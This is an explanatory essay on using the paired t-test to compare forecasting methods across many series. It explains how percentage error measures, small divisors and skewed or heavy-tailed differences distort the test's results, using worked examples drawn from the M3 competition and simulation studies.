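# The paired t-test for comparing forecasting methods across many series: why it is fragile and what to use instead

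## The table of errors and the paired t-test

A forecasting method uses the past of a series, such as the monthly sales of one product or the weekly cases of a disease in one region, to predict its future. To choose between two methods, forecasters usually run both on many series, measure the errors on data that neither method has seen, and compare the averages. The method with the lower average error might not do better on a different collection of series. One of the oldest statistical tools for judging whether it would is the paired t-test, which William Gosset published in 1908 under the pen name "Student".

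The paired t-test is simple to compute and more robust than its critics often admit, but it can still mislead. A few series with enormous errors can dominate the result, and percentage errors tend to produce such series. Series affected by the same recession or heat wave provide less information than the same number of independent series. An analyst who compares twenty methods at once will find some "significant" differences by chance.

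### One row per series

The paired t-test starts from a table of errors with a row for each of n series and a column for each of two methods, A and B. The analyst cuts every series at some date, gives both methods the data before the cut, and keeps the rest as the held-out period. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this a fixed-origin evaluation; in a rolling-origin evaluation, the cut moves forward and each series yields several test periods. An error measure, such as the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors), summarises a method's errors on one series as a single number, where lower is better. Subtracting B's number from A's gives the difference d for that series, so a negative d favours A. The t-test uses only these n differences.

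The conclusion a paired t-test supports depends on what n counts. Here n is the number of series. *SETAR-Tree* (2022), a paper on a tree-based forecasting method, defends this convention on the ground that averaging over whole data sets first would throw information away. *FreqLens* (2026), which proposes a neural forecasting model, includes paired t-tests with n = 5, where n counts training runs of the same model on the same data with different random seeds. On a weather data set, its squared error is lower than a rival model's by 0.1153 on average, and the runs vary so little that this gap is 87 times the standard deviation of the differences. This is good evidence that another training run would give a similar result, but hardly any evidence about another data set.

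Economists more often compare a single pair of forecasts over many dates. They usually use the Diebold–Mariano test (1995), which works on the differences between the forecasts' errors over time and has to allow for correlation between neighbouring dates.

### Why forecasters began to test

For a long time, forecasting researchers mostly ranked methods by their average errors, even though *Accuracy of Extrapolation Methods* (Makridakis et al., 1982), the report on the first Makridakis forecasting competition, had already discussed how the results might have differed with another set of series.

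The best-known case is the third contest in that line, the M3 competition, whose results Makridakis and Hibon (2000) published in *The M3-Competition*. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the organisers wanted to replicate and extend the two earlier contests with more series and more methods, especially neural networks. They used 3,003 series, from company data to demography, which the International Institute of Forecasters breaks down into 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 others. They scored 24 methods on five measures of accuracy. On the most prominent, a percentage error called sMAPE, the two best methods averaged 13.01 and 13.19. That gap of 0.18 points could reflect a real difference between the methods or just the choice of series. Makridakis and Hibon based their main conclusions on descriptive statistics alone, as Koning, Franses and colleagues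 (2005) pointed out in *The M3 Competition* before running the missing tests themselves.

Diebold and Mariano had made the same complaint about economics in 1995, writing of "literally thousands of forecast-accuracy comparisons" that ignored sampling uncertainty. By 2002 the forecasting researchers Fildes and Stekler were telling colleagues to always test the difference between two sets of errors.

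Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, quotes both statements to argue against them. He says a forecaster has to pick a method, and a result of "no significant difference" does not settle which one. The hypothesis of exactly equal accuracy is also implausible from the start, since all the models are rough approximations to a complicated world. In one of his simulations, with ten forecasts per series, the Diebold–Mariano test did not decide between two simple models in about 90% of the cases he considered.

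Ten forecasts are very few, so the 90% should not worry someone with 3,000 series. The argument about decisions is better. If A and B cost the same to run and somebody needs a forecast by Monday, the sensible choice is the one with the lower average error, even if the difference is not significant. Testing is useful when the analyst wants to make a general claim ("A is more accurate on retail series"), or when switching to A costs money that would be wasted if its lower error were a fluke.

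### The statistic

Write d̄ for the mean of the n differences and s for their standard deviation, with n − 1 as the divisor. The paired t statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

The denominator, s/√n, is the standard error, which is roughly how much the mean difference would vary across repeated samples of n series. So t is the mean difference measured in standard errors.

The running example has ten series. The differences on the first nine are −1.0, −2.0, −1.5, −0.5, −2.5, −1.2, −1.8, −0.8 and −2.2. If the tenth is −1.5, A has the lower error on every series, the mean difference is −1.5, s is 0.64, the standard error is 0.20, and t is about −7.4.

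To judge whether −7.4 is large, the analyst starts from the *null hypothesis* that the mean difference is zero across the whole population of series from which these ten came. If that is true and the conditions below hold, t follows a known bell-shaped curve, the t distribution with n − 1 *degrees of freedom*. Here that is nine, because the ten deviations from the mean add up to zero and any nine determine the tenth. The curve has thicker tails than the normal curve because s is itself only an estimate, and an imprecise one when n is small. In *The Probable Error of a Mean*, Student worked out how far off the normal curve would be with ten observations. For the claim that the population mean lies no more than 1.3 standard deviations above the sample mean, the normal curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 in favour, when the real odds are about 550 to 1.

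The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a t at least as far from zero as the one observed. For t = −7.4 with nine degrees of freedom, it is about 0.00004. The p-value is still often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Analysts customarily declare a difference when p falls below 0.05. If the test works properly, they will then declare one in 5% of the cases where none exists. That 5% is the nominal *false-positive rate*, and much of the argument over the t-test concerns how far the actual rate strays from it. *Power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size that does exist. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) provide an example in *Foundation or Formula?*, which compares TimesFM-3, a large pre-trained forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on simulated series, 200 to a scenario. The standard error of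 the paired difference between TimesFM-3 and the strongest classical method was typically 2.1% of the classical method's average error. A true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide to have an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, which here means about 6% of that average error. The paper gives the same figure for the smallest gap it could reliably detect. It adds that failing to detect a gap between two methods does not show that they are equivalent.

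### Why subtract first

Subtracting one method's error from the other's on each series removes the difficulty that both methods share. Comparing the two columns of errors as if they came from unrelated samples would waste most of the information, because some series are far harder to forecast than others, whatever the method. In a comparison on the M3 data in *A novel weighted approach for time series forecasting based on visibility graph* (2021), four benchmark methods have average errors between 17.0 and 17.6 on the yearly series and between 5.0 and 5.6 on the group labelled "other". The error changes by about twelve points between the groups, but by less than one point between methods within a group.

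Student's first example used paired data from ten patients, who had each taken two versions of a sleeping drug. He tabulated the extra hours of sleep that each version gave them. The standard deviations were 1.70 hours for one drug and 1.90 for the other. If the two sets of responses had been unrelated, their differences would have had a standard deviation of about 2.55, but it was only 1.17, which Student attributed to the same patient reacting similarly to both drugs. In modern terms, the paired t is about 4.1. Treating the two columns as separate groups would reduce it to about 1.9, which is not significant at the usual level.

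Pairing helps more when the errors of the two methods are more strongly correlated. It helps a lot with two variants of the same model, which tend to fail on the same series. It helps less when the methods have little in common, and it would do harm if one tended to fail where the other succeeded.

### What the test needs

The n series should behave like independent draws from the population of interest. Lecture notes from the University of York give the example of a group of 100 observations, which must not be ten subjects with ten observations each. The forecasting equivalent is ten products in ten shops, entered as 100 series. In the study by Ebrahim and colleagues, the series are independent because a computer generated each one separately. Real series may not be, since 731 of the M3 series, for example, are macroeconomic, and a recession would affect many of them at once. *SETAR-Tree*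 justifies treating its series as separate entities partly by noting that the trained methods forecast each one in isolation, but this does not make the series independent, because the same shock can still affect several of them.

The other requirement is that the sample mean d̄ be close to normally distributed. The differences themselves need not be normal, though people often say they must be. Normal differences make the test exact for any n, but by the central limit theorem the mean of many independent draws approaches a normal distribution even when the draws are not normal, provided their variance is finite. SOWISO's *Testing for Differences in Means and Proportions*, an online course, requires normal differences only when n is below 30, and Hewamalage and colleagues use the same threshold. The textbook chapter *Statistical validity conditions* sets the line at 25 and calls that a rough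 figure. The number needed depends on how lopsided the differences are, so no threshold based only on n can be safe for every error measure. Student assumed normal data in his derivation but expected trouble only from very extreme departures.

### The tenth series

Now change one number. The nine differences stay as they were, and on the tenth series A fails badly, with d = +10.

| | Tenth difference −1.5 | Tenth difference +10 |
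|---|---|---|
| Mean of d | −1.5 | −0.35 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.64 | 3.69 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| t | −7.4 | −0.30 |
| p | 0.00004 | 0.77 |
| Series on which A wins | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A still wins on nine series out of ten, but the t-test no longer gives evidence that A is better, because the one bad series pulls the mean difference towards zero and makes s nearly six times as large.

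Whether the t-test is the wrong test depends on the *target quantity*, the feature of the differences that the analyst cares about. The t-test concerns their mean. If the errors translate into money, a method that gains a little on nine series and loses heavily on one may not be the better choice, and ten series are too few to tell how often the heavy loss occurs. For an analyst who wants to know which method does better on a typical series, the median difference, which is −1.35, or the share of series on which A wins is more suitable.

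The same split turns up in real comparisons, and it can run the other way. Ebrahim and colleagues checked their results with both a t-test and a rank-based test, which agreed in 163 of 180 comparisons. The largest cluster of disagreements came from series of intermittent demand, where most values are zero. On these series, the t-test strongly favoured TimesFM-3 over the naive rule of repeating the last value (p < 0.0001), while the rank-based test showed no sign of a difference. Both tests had worked correctly. TimesFM-3 was slightly less accurate on roughly two thirds of the series, but its mean error was lower because the naive rule failed badly on a minority.

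Before applying any formula, the analyst decides whether the question is about a difference in average loss, a difference in the typical series, or how often one method wins. The analyst then chooses the error measure, which determines what the differences look like and whether values like that +10 are rare or routine. The next steps are to pick a test that suits both the question and the differences, and to work out how many independent pieces of information the n series contain. If the table has more than two methods, the p-values need a correction for the number of comparisons. Finally, the analyst decides what to report beside the p-value, starting with the size of the difference.

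## Choosing the error measure: what percentage errors do to the differences

When all the series share a unit and are of similar size, an analyst can use the mean absolute error (MAE) of each method directly in the paired t-test, but most collections are more mixed. As the textbook chapter *Error measures* points out, an MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. In a t-test on raw errors, the fast-selling products would dominate the result. Analysts therefore divide the errors by something that reflects the size of the series. The choice of divisor affects the t-test more than people tend to expect, and in bad cases the differences no longer have a mean to test.

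Businesses commonly measure forecast error as a percentage of the actual value. In three surveys from 1995 to 2007 collected in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and at most 10% used the squared error.

### The formulas

Take one series with actual values y and forecasts f over the held-out period. The *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the actual value:

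MAPE = 100 × mean of |y − f| / |y|

The *symmetric MAPE* (sMAPE) divides by the average of the actual and the forecast:

sMAPE = 100 × mean of 2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

The *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE) takes its divisor from the series' own past. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it because other measures kept producing infinite or undefined values on ordinary data. The divisor, q, is the average error that a naive forecast, which repeats the previous value, would have made over the history:

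MASE = (mean of |y − f| over the held-out period) / q

For seasonal data, the naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. The *root mean squared scaled error* (RMSSE) uses squared errors in both the numerator and the divisor, then takes the square root of the ratio. A MASE above 1 need not mean a method is bad, because the held-out forecasts often reach many steps ahead while the usual naive forecast in the divisor reaches only one. *Error measures* cites competitive methods with average MASE values of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

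The sMAPE comes in several versions, which agree only if no actual or forecast is negative. Rob Hyndman compares them in his blog post *Errors on percentage errors*. Scott Armstrong's original 1985 version and the report on the M3 competition both use the plain sum y + f in the denominator. Spyros Makridakis took the absolute value of the sum in 1993. Chen and Yang took the absolute value of each term in an unpublished 2004 paper, which gives the formula above. The table shows the result of each version for an actual of 100 and two absurd forecasts.

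| Denominator (before halving) | Score of forecast −50 | Score of forecast −150 | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| y + f | 600% | −1,000% | −∞ to ∞ |
| absolute value of (y + f) | 600% | 1,000% | 0 to ∞ |
| absolute y + absolute f | 200% | 200% | 0 to 200% |

With the plain sum, the forecast of −150 gets a score of −1,000% and improves the method's average. Armstrong gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200 and the M3 report gave −200 to 200, but according to Hyndman both were wrong. The choice of version matters for M3 because some of the submitted forecasts were negative, although the actuals were all positive. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 figures with any version. Anyone comparing a new method with M3 entrants should recompute the errors from the original forecasts, available in the R package Mcomp. In the rest of this section, sMAPE means the version with both absolute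 values.

### Over-forecasts and under-forecasts

With an actual of 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 both miss by 50 and have a MAPE of 50%. The sMAPE is 40% for the forecast of 150 and 66.7% for the forecast of 50, because its denominator includes the forecast. sMAPE is symmetric only in the sense that swapping the actual and the forecast leaves it unchanged. An actual of 100 with a forecast of 150 has a MAPE of 50%, while an actual of 150 with a forecast of 100 has a MAPE of 33.3%, and the sMAPE is 40% in both cases.

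Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, showed that sMAPE treats errors above and below the actual very differently, especially when the errors are large. This is because sMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual. Forecasts of half the actual and twice the actual both score 66.7%, so when the actual is 100, an under-forecast of 50 gets the same score as an over-forecast of 100. They also showed that sMAPE does not always rise with the absolute error. For example, in Makridakis's 1993 version, when the actual is 100, a forecast of −150 scores 1,000% but a forecast of −300 scores only 400%, even though its error is much larger.

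sMAPE can make a t-test significant even when two methods have equal absolute errors. If method A always forecasts 50% too high and method B always 50% too low, their absolute errors and MAPEs are identical on every series, so the difference d is always zero on either measure. On sMAPE, d is −26.7 points on every series, in A's favor.

Hyndman does not find the long dispute over symmetry very useful, because whether symmetry matters, and on which scale, depends on the problem. Researchers have also made mistakes about it, and he admits that he and Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry wrong in 2006. But if one of the two methods being compared tends to forecast higher than the other, part of the mean difference will come from the error measure.

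### When the actual is close to zero

MAPE has a worse problem than asymmetry, which shows up when actual values are small. If both forecasts lie above the actual, the difference between their percentage errors is

(f_A − y)/y − (f_B − y)/y = (f_A − f_B)/y

When both forecasts are above the actual, the lower one has the smaller percentage error, and the difference between the two errors is the gap between the forecasts divided by the actual. With an actual of 100 and forecasts of 106 and 101, the difference is 5 percentage points. With an actual of 1 and forecasts of 15 and 10, the gap is still five units but the difference is 500 points, as much as a hundred periods like the first combined. This is one way to get a value like the +10 that ruined the ten-series example.

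If actuals can come arbitrarily close to zero, the mean of 1/|y| may be infinite. This happens when the probability density of the actual is positive at zero, as it is for an exponential or normal distribution. The expected MAPE is then infinite for any fixed forecast other than zero, and the difference between two methods generally has no finite mean either. The t-test still returns a number, but there is no population mean for d̄ to estimate, and a larger sample does not help because it contains even smaller actuals. Even when the mean exists, the variance can be infinite, in which case the central limit theorem that the test relies on does not apply.

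Gneiting simulated such a case. He generated 100,000 values of a volatile asset whose price often falls close to zero, and scored several forecasters on them. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast its true mean, while the "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician's absolute percentage error averaged about 258,000 times the actual value, against 14,000 times for the pessimist. A forecast of 0.0000000001 every day did best, with an average error of 1.00, or 100%. None of these averages would be suitable for a t-test.

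The same mechanism operates in company data, but its effects are milder. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, examined 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer and found many percentage errors above 100%. They note that these often reflect a low actual value and need not mean a harmful mistake. They also cite several studies in which experts' manual adjustments to statistical forecasts improved the median percentage error but worsened the mean. The problem is sometimes much worse in machine learning papers, where Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing MAPE used on series with values between −1 and 1.

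MAPE is undefined when an actual value is zero, and some software then drops the period without warning. *Error measures* objects that dropping it treats forecasts of 100 and 1,000 as equally good when nothing sold, which is hard to defend if production is based on the forecast.

### What the bound on sMAPE buys

A t-test on sMAPE cannot go wrong in that way. Each series scores between 0 and 200%, so d lies between −200 and +200 points and always has a finite mean and variance. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting*, count this resistance to outliers as an advantage of sMAPE, despite its asymmetry. If d for one series in 3,003 changes from −200 to +200, the mean difference moves by 0.13 points. In the ten-series case it could still move by 40 points, so the bound helps mainly in large collections.

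When the actual value is zero, the symmetric percentage error reduces to 2|f|/|f|, where f is the forecast, so every nonzero forecast scores 200%. A forecast of 0.01 and a forecast of 1,000 get the same score. If the forecast is also zero, the formula gives 0/0, which analysts usually count as zero error. Under that convention, two methods' errors in such a period differ by either 0 or 200 percentage points.

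Suppose a spare part sells 5 units in each of four months of the year and none in the other eight. Method A forecasts 0.04 every month and method B forecasts 0, which are the same forecast for practical purposes. A's sMAPE is 198.9% and B's is 66.7%, so d is 132 points in favour of B. Rounding A's forecasts to whole numbers would remove the difference. If a retailer's catalogue has a few hundred such parts, a t-test on sMAPE may mostly detect which method rounds.

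Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, collects these problems and adds that, for count data, the forecast with the best expected sMAPE is always a whole number, and is zero if sales are rare enough. He concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and should not be used. This seems right for series that contain zeros. For series that stay well above zero, sMAPE and MAPE are close to each other when errors are small, so there seems little reason to use both. When actuals are positive but occasionally small, the bound on sMAPE keeps the t-test stable, while MAPE would not. This stability matters only if the analyst cares about the mean difference in sMAPE, and few decisions depend on that.

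Others have tried to repair the measure. *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposed a version called msMAPE, meant to handle both large values and series full of zeros, as long as nothing is negative. Chen and Yang had already used that name for a modified sMAPE with an extra term in the denominator. With this term, when the actual is zero, the score is no longer automatically 200%, and a small forecast scores better than a large one. Chen and colleagues note that the asymmetry remains. Another repair, for MAPE, gives a zero actual a score of f/(1 + f), where f is the forecast, and every other actual the usual percentage error. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses this version and notes that the best forecast under it is often zero when low values and zeros are very likely. So a repaired measure can be computable and still not reward useful forecasts.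 *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025), a reply to Smyl, recommended simulating how any error measure behaves in a range of situations, which is good advice for old measures too.

### The divisor in MASE

MASE divides once per series, and by the same number for both methods:

d = (MAE of A − MAE of B) / q

Since q is positive, dividing by it cannot change the sign of d, so method A has the lower MASE on a series exactly when it has the lower MAE. The divisor only sets how much weight the series gets. Percentage errors divide each period's error by a different number, so the method with the lower MAE on a series can easily have the higher MAPE.

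That weight can be very uneven. Suppose a product's recorded sales are 20, 20, 20, 21 and 20. The naive errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so q is 0.5. If sales then jump and the two methods' MAEs differ by 10 units, d is 20, while d on other series may be around 0.1. If the history is completely flat, q is 0 and MASE is undefined. Davydenko and Fildes trace the outliers in MASE to small divisors like this one, and say they are most likely in short series.

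A short history also makes q noisy even when nothing unusual has happened. In the simulations of Ebrahim and colleagues, 24 months of a seasonal series leave only 12 seasonal differences from which to estimate q. On one seasonal process, the standard deviation of q across repeated simulations was 33% of its mean with 24 months of data and 9% with 200. On another process, it was between 34% and 44% at every length. They conclude that absolute MASE levels in those scenarios are imprecise, while ratios between two methods on the same series are affected much less, because q cancels. But q does not cancel from the difference d, so two series on which A's advantage is the same in real terms can enter the t-test with quite different values of d.

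Davydenko and Fildes raise another objection to averaging MASE. If a method has half the benchmark's error on one series and twice its error on another, the average of the two ratios is 1.25, which makes the benchmark look better. They therefore prefer to average the ratios with the geometric mean.

### Every measure has its own best forecast

Even if a method gives the exact probability of every outcome, its forecast still has to be a single number, and the best number depends on the error measure.

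If the full probability distribution of the next value is known, its mean has the lowest expected squared error and its median has the lowest expected absolute error. MASE is the MAE divided by a constant fixed by the history, so its best forecast is also the median. The expected percentage error is the expected value of |y − f|/y, where y is the outcome and f the forecast. If p is the density of y, this is proportional to the expected absolute error under a new distribution with density proportional to p(y)/y. The best forecast for MAPE is therefore the median of that new distribution, which Gneiting calls the (−1)-median. Dividing by y shifts probability towards small values, so this forecast is never above the ordinary median.

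For a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), the median is exp(μ), and the best forecast under MAPE is exp(μ − σ²). Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* uses the example μ = σ² = 1, which gives 4.5, 2.7 and 1.0, respectively. The table gives the expected error of each forecast, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE |
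|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (mean) | **5.87** | 3.43 | 197% |
| 2.7 (median) | 6.13 | **3.06** | 113% |
| 1.0 (best for MAPE) | 6.83 | 3.60 | **68%** |

All three forecasts use the same complete knowledge of the distribution. A t-test on the MAPEs of a few hundred such series would show the forecast of 1.0 to be far better than the forecast of 4.5, and the p-value would be correct. But that result would be a poor reason to adopt a method that forecasts less than a quarter of average sales.

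The review *Forecasting* (2020) says only that the best forecast under sMAPE has no name and must be computed numerically. In the lognormal case it is the median, because sMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual and the logarithm of a lognormal variable is symmetrically distributed, but it generally differs from the median for other distributions.

The effect occurs even without a skewed distribution, as rolls of a die show. The average roll is 3.5, but *Error measures* gives an expected MAPE of 71% for always forecasting 3.5 and 52% for always forecasting 2. Suppose each die is a series, with one roll as its held-out period. The forecast of 3.5 has the lower percentage error when the die shows 3, 4, 5 or 6, so it is better on about two thirds of the dice. But the forecast of 2 is better by 150 percentage points when the die shows 1, and it is never worse by more than 37.5. The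 mean difference is 19 points in favour of forecasting 2, and with 400 dice the paired t would typically be about −5.5.

Tofallis argues in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* that choosing among methods by MAPE systematically picks those that predict too low. *Error measures* describes how a forecaster with a MAPE target could exploit this by cutting every software forecast by, say, 10%.

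The loss used to train the models can also bias the comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare methods on MAE after training only the proposed model to minimise absolute error and all its competitors to minimise squared error. The competitors are then trained to forecast the mean, although the median minimises expected MAE. On skewed data they will tend to lose even if they are equally good at forecasting, and a larger number of series only makes the result more significant.

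### The forecast of zero

Intermittent demand is the extreme case. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series in which a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units, so average demand is 1.5 units per period. A forecast of 1.5 misses by 1.5 in the 70% of periods without a sale and by about 3.5 in the others, which gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 2.1. A forecast of zero has an MAE of only 1.5. Since the median of the distribution is zero, no other forecast does better on MAE or MASE. The forecast of 1.5 does better on squared error, with an average of about 6.5, compared with 8.7 for the forecast of zero.

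At first, TimesFM-3, whose point forecast is a median, looked very strong on these series. Its MASE was 22% to 27% below that of the best general-purpose classical method, with p-values under 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests. Ebrahim and colleagues then added a method that forecasts zero in every period. It had the lowest MASE at every series length, between 0.668 and 0.718, against 0.683 to 0.780 for TimesFM-3. On RMSSE, the zero forecast scored 0.785 to 0.825, worse than the 0.692 to 0.744 of a plain average of past values.

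They also used the mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the point forecast instead of the median, leaving the model and its quantiles unchanged. The model's MASE rose to between 0.915 and 1.002, about the same as the classical methods, and its RMSSE fell to between 0.694 and 0.760, about the same as forecasting the average of past values. So the significant advantage on MASE came from forecasting values close to zero, and a shop that ordered stock by those forecasts would repeatedly run out.

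### How to choose

The error measure should match the number that the forecast's users need. According to Kolassa, they usually want a forecast that is right on average, which is the mean, and squared errors and RMSSE suit that target. If a typical value is more useful, the target is the median and MASE suits it, except on series where most values are zero. Gneiting's rule is that whoever asks for forecasts should either announce the error measure beforehand or say which feature of the distribution to report. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure whether each method happened to forecast the feature that the error measure favors.

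RMSSE is more sensitive to outliers than measures based on absolute errors. In a ten-period example from *Error measures*, changing one actual from 10 to 20 raises the mean absolute error from 1 to 1.8 and the mean squared error from 1 to 9, so the root mean squared error rises from 1 to 3. RMSSE is therefore also more likely to produce the extreme differences that cause problems for a t-test. I would still use it when the mean is what matters, because a different test can handle extreme differences but can't correct a measure that rewards forecasting the wrong quantity.

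Scaling is sometimes unnecessary. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for US states, scored point forecasts by their unscaled absolute error. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, but MAPE would score the two the same. However, with absolute errors the large states dominate the average, so the effective sample size in a t-test is smaller than n.

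MAPE is defensible when the actuals are positive and well away from zero and the users think in percentages. It makes no sense for temperatures, where zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. Hyndman would use MAPE where it makes sense and MASE elsewhere, and sees little point in sMAPE except for comparison with published M3 results. If users insist on a percentage, the *weighted MAPE* is safer. It divides the sum of a series' absolute errors by the sum of its actuals, so a single month with low sales cannot make it huge, and it is defined unless all the actuals are zero. The forecast that minimizes it is still close to the median, and Davydenko and Fildes warn that the measure can be unreliable on series with trends or seasonal patterns, whose mean is not stable.

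Sorting the series by divisor before running the test helps show whether a few with tiny actuals or flat histories produce most of the variance of d. If they do, the t-test result depends mainly on those series. Each method's mean signed error (forecast minus actual) also belongs beside the chosen measure. If A beats B on MASE but loses on RMSSE and has a clearly negative signed error, A probably just forecasts lower.

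## Skewed and heavy-tailed differences: when the t-test misleads and when it holds

Even with a suitable error measure, a few series can have differences many times larger than the rest. These differences add noise that can hide a real advantage, which reduces the t-test's power. When they mostly have the same sign, they can also make one method look significantly better although both have the same average error. These false positives are the more serious problem because they tend to favour a method that occasionally fails badly.

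### How one extreme series costs power

Fix all the differences except one, D. Let m be the mean of the other n − 1 differences and v the average of their squared deviations from m. With D included, the mean is ((n − 1)m + D)/n and the variance s² is v + (D − m)²/n, so

t = ((n − 1)m + D) / √(nv + (D − m)²)

*The Impact of an Extreme Observation in a Paired Samples Design* (Derrick, Broad and colleagues, 2017) derives this formula and its limit. When D is enormous, the numerator and denominator are both roughly the size of D, so t approaches 1, or −1 if D is negative. The other series no longer matter, and a t of 1 or −1 is not significant at any usual level.

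In the ten-series example, m is −1.5 and v is 0.407. The table shows what happens as the tenth difference changes.

| Tenth difference D | Mean of d | s | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.50 | 0.64 | −7.4 | 0.00004 |
| −5 | −1.85 | 1.28 | −4.6 | 0.001 |
| −10 | −2.35 | 2.76 | −2.7 | 0.025 |
| −20 | −3.35 | 5.89 | −1.8 | 0.11 |
| −100 | −11.35 | 31.2 | −1.2 | 0.28 |
| +100 | 8.65 | 32.1 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

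In the first five rows, A wins on every series and its average advantage grows from row to row. Yet the evidence for A weakens, and once D falls below about −13 the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. Derrick and colleagues call this the extreme observation paradox. In their simulations, they added one stray value to samples of normal differences whose true mean was half a standard deviation from zero. A large stray value reduced the test's power even when it had the same sign as the true mean, and the loss was worst in the smallest samples.

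For a question about the mean, this caution is reasonable, since ten series cannot show how often such large gains occur.

The problem remains in a large collection if the variance still comes from a few series. With k equally extreme differences on the same side, t approaches √(k(n − 1)/(n − k)), which is about √k when n is large. At least four such series are needed for t to reach 2, whether the collection has 100 series or 3,000.

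### How skewness produces false positives

Suppose A and B have the same mean error across the population, but A is usually slightly better and occasionally much worse. The differences then have a long tail on the positive side.

A sample with unusually few of A's failures has a mean that is too low, which favours A. Its s is also too small, because the failures account for most of the spread. Dividing a mean that is too negative by a standard error that is too small gives a t far below zero. A sample with more failures than usual has a mean that is too high, but its s is also large, which keeps t modest. So t has a long negative tail, although the differences have a long positive one.

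The *skewness* γ measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one. When both methods have the same mean error, a first-order correction to the normal curve gives

P(t ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(2x² + 1)φ(x) / (6√n)

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to its left.

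The correction comes from the correlation between the sample mean and s. Let Z be the mean difference divided by its true standard error, σ/√n. For a given Z, s² is on average about σ²(1 + γZ/√n). Since t has s in the denominator, t ≈ Z − γZ²/(2√n). Because Z² is never negative, a positive γ lowers t in both tails.

With γ = 2, n = 50 and the usual cut-offs of ±1.96, the correction is 2 × 8.68 × 0.0584 / 42.4, or 0.024. The lower tail therefore has a probability of about 4.9% and the upper tail about 0.1%, instead of 2.5% each. If σ were known, the imbalance would be milder and in the other direction, with about 1.7% in the lower tail and 3.3% in the upper.

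The two-sided false-positive rate is still about 5%, so checking that rate alone would not reveal a problem. But nearly all the false positives favour A, the method with the rare bad failures. A one-sided 5% test of whether A is better would give a false positive about 8% of the time.

The two errors cancel only until the upper tail's rejection probability reaches zero. Once γ/√n exceeds about 0.3, the total rejection rate rises above 5%. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, simulated the ordinary t-test on several populations with a true mean of zero. The table gives the percentage of samples with a significant result at the nominal 5% level.

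| Population | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| t distribution, 3 degrees of freedom (symmetric, heavy tails) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Lognormal | 10.0 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Pareto, tail index 0.4 (one very heavy tail) | 13.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% lognormal | 18.8 | 15.4 | 9.6 |

The lognormal distribution has a skewness of about 6.2, for which the formula gives false-positive rates of about 9.9%, 7.7% and 5.0% at the three sample sizes, close to what Müller found. The t-test performs worst in the last row, which most resembles a comparison between a steady method and one that occasionally fails.

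By the same formula, keeping each tail within one percentage point of 2.5% takes at least about 72γ² series. That is about 290 series when γ is 2 and about 2,700 for the lognormal. With 30 series, the usual textbook threshold, γ would have to be below about 0.65. Estimating γ from the sample helps only a little, because a sample that misses the long tail also understates the skewness.

### Heavier tails still

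The correction needs a finite third moment, meaning that the average cubed deviation in the population is finite. The Pareto distribution in the table has a finite variance but no finite third moment. Müller shows that the normal approximation improves more slowly than usual for such populations. With a tail index of 0.4, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many series, rather than four times as many.

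If the differences have infinite variance, the t-statistic does not approach a normal distribution as the number of series grows. The sample standard deviation s can still be computed, but it does not converge. It tends to grow as series are added, because larger collections contain larger extremes, and the few largest differences still make up a substantial share of the total. If percentage errors cause the problem, switching to a better error measure will help more than switching to a better test.

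### Why symmetry protects the t-test

The t-test works well despite heavy tails when the two methods' errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the labels A and B would not change the probability of any pair of errors on a series. A difference of +10 is then as likely as −10, so the differences are symmetric around zero and γ is 0. Errors from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds are exchangeable, and those from two variants of one model may be nearly so.

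When the differences are symmetric but heavy-tailed, the false-positive rate of the 5% t-test is usually slightly below 5%, as in the t-distribution row of Müller's table, because one extreme value pulls t towards 1 or −1, where it is not significant. Müller also cites a proof that the 5% test remains valid at every sample size for normal differences whose spread varies randomly from one series to another. This describes many scaled errors fairly well, since some series are far noisier than others.

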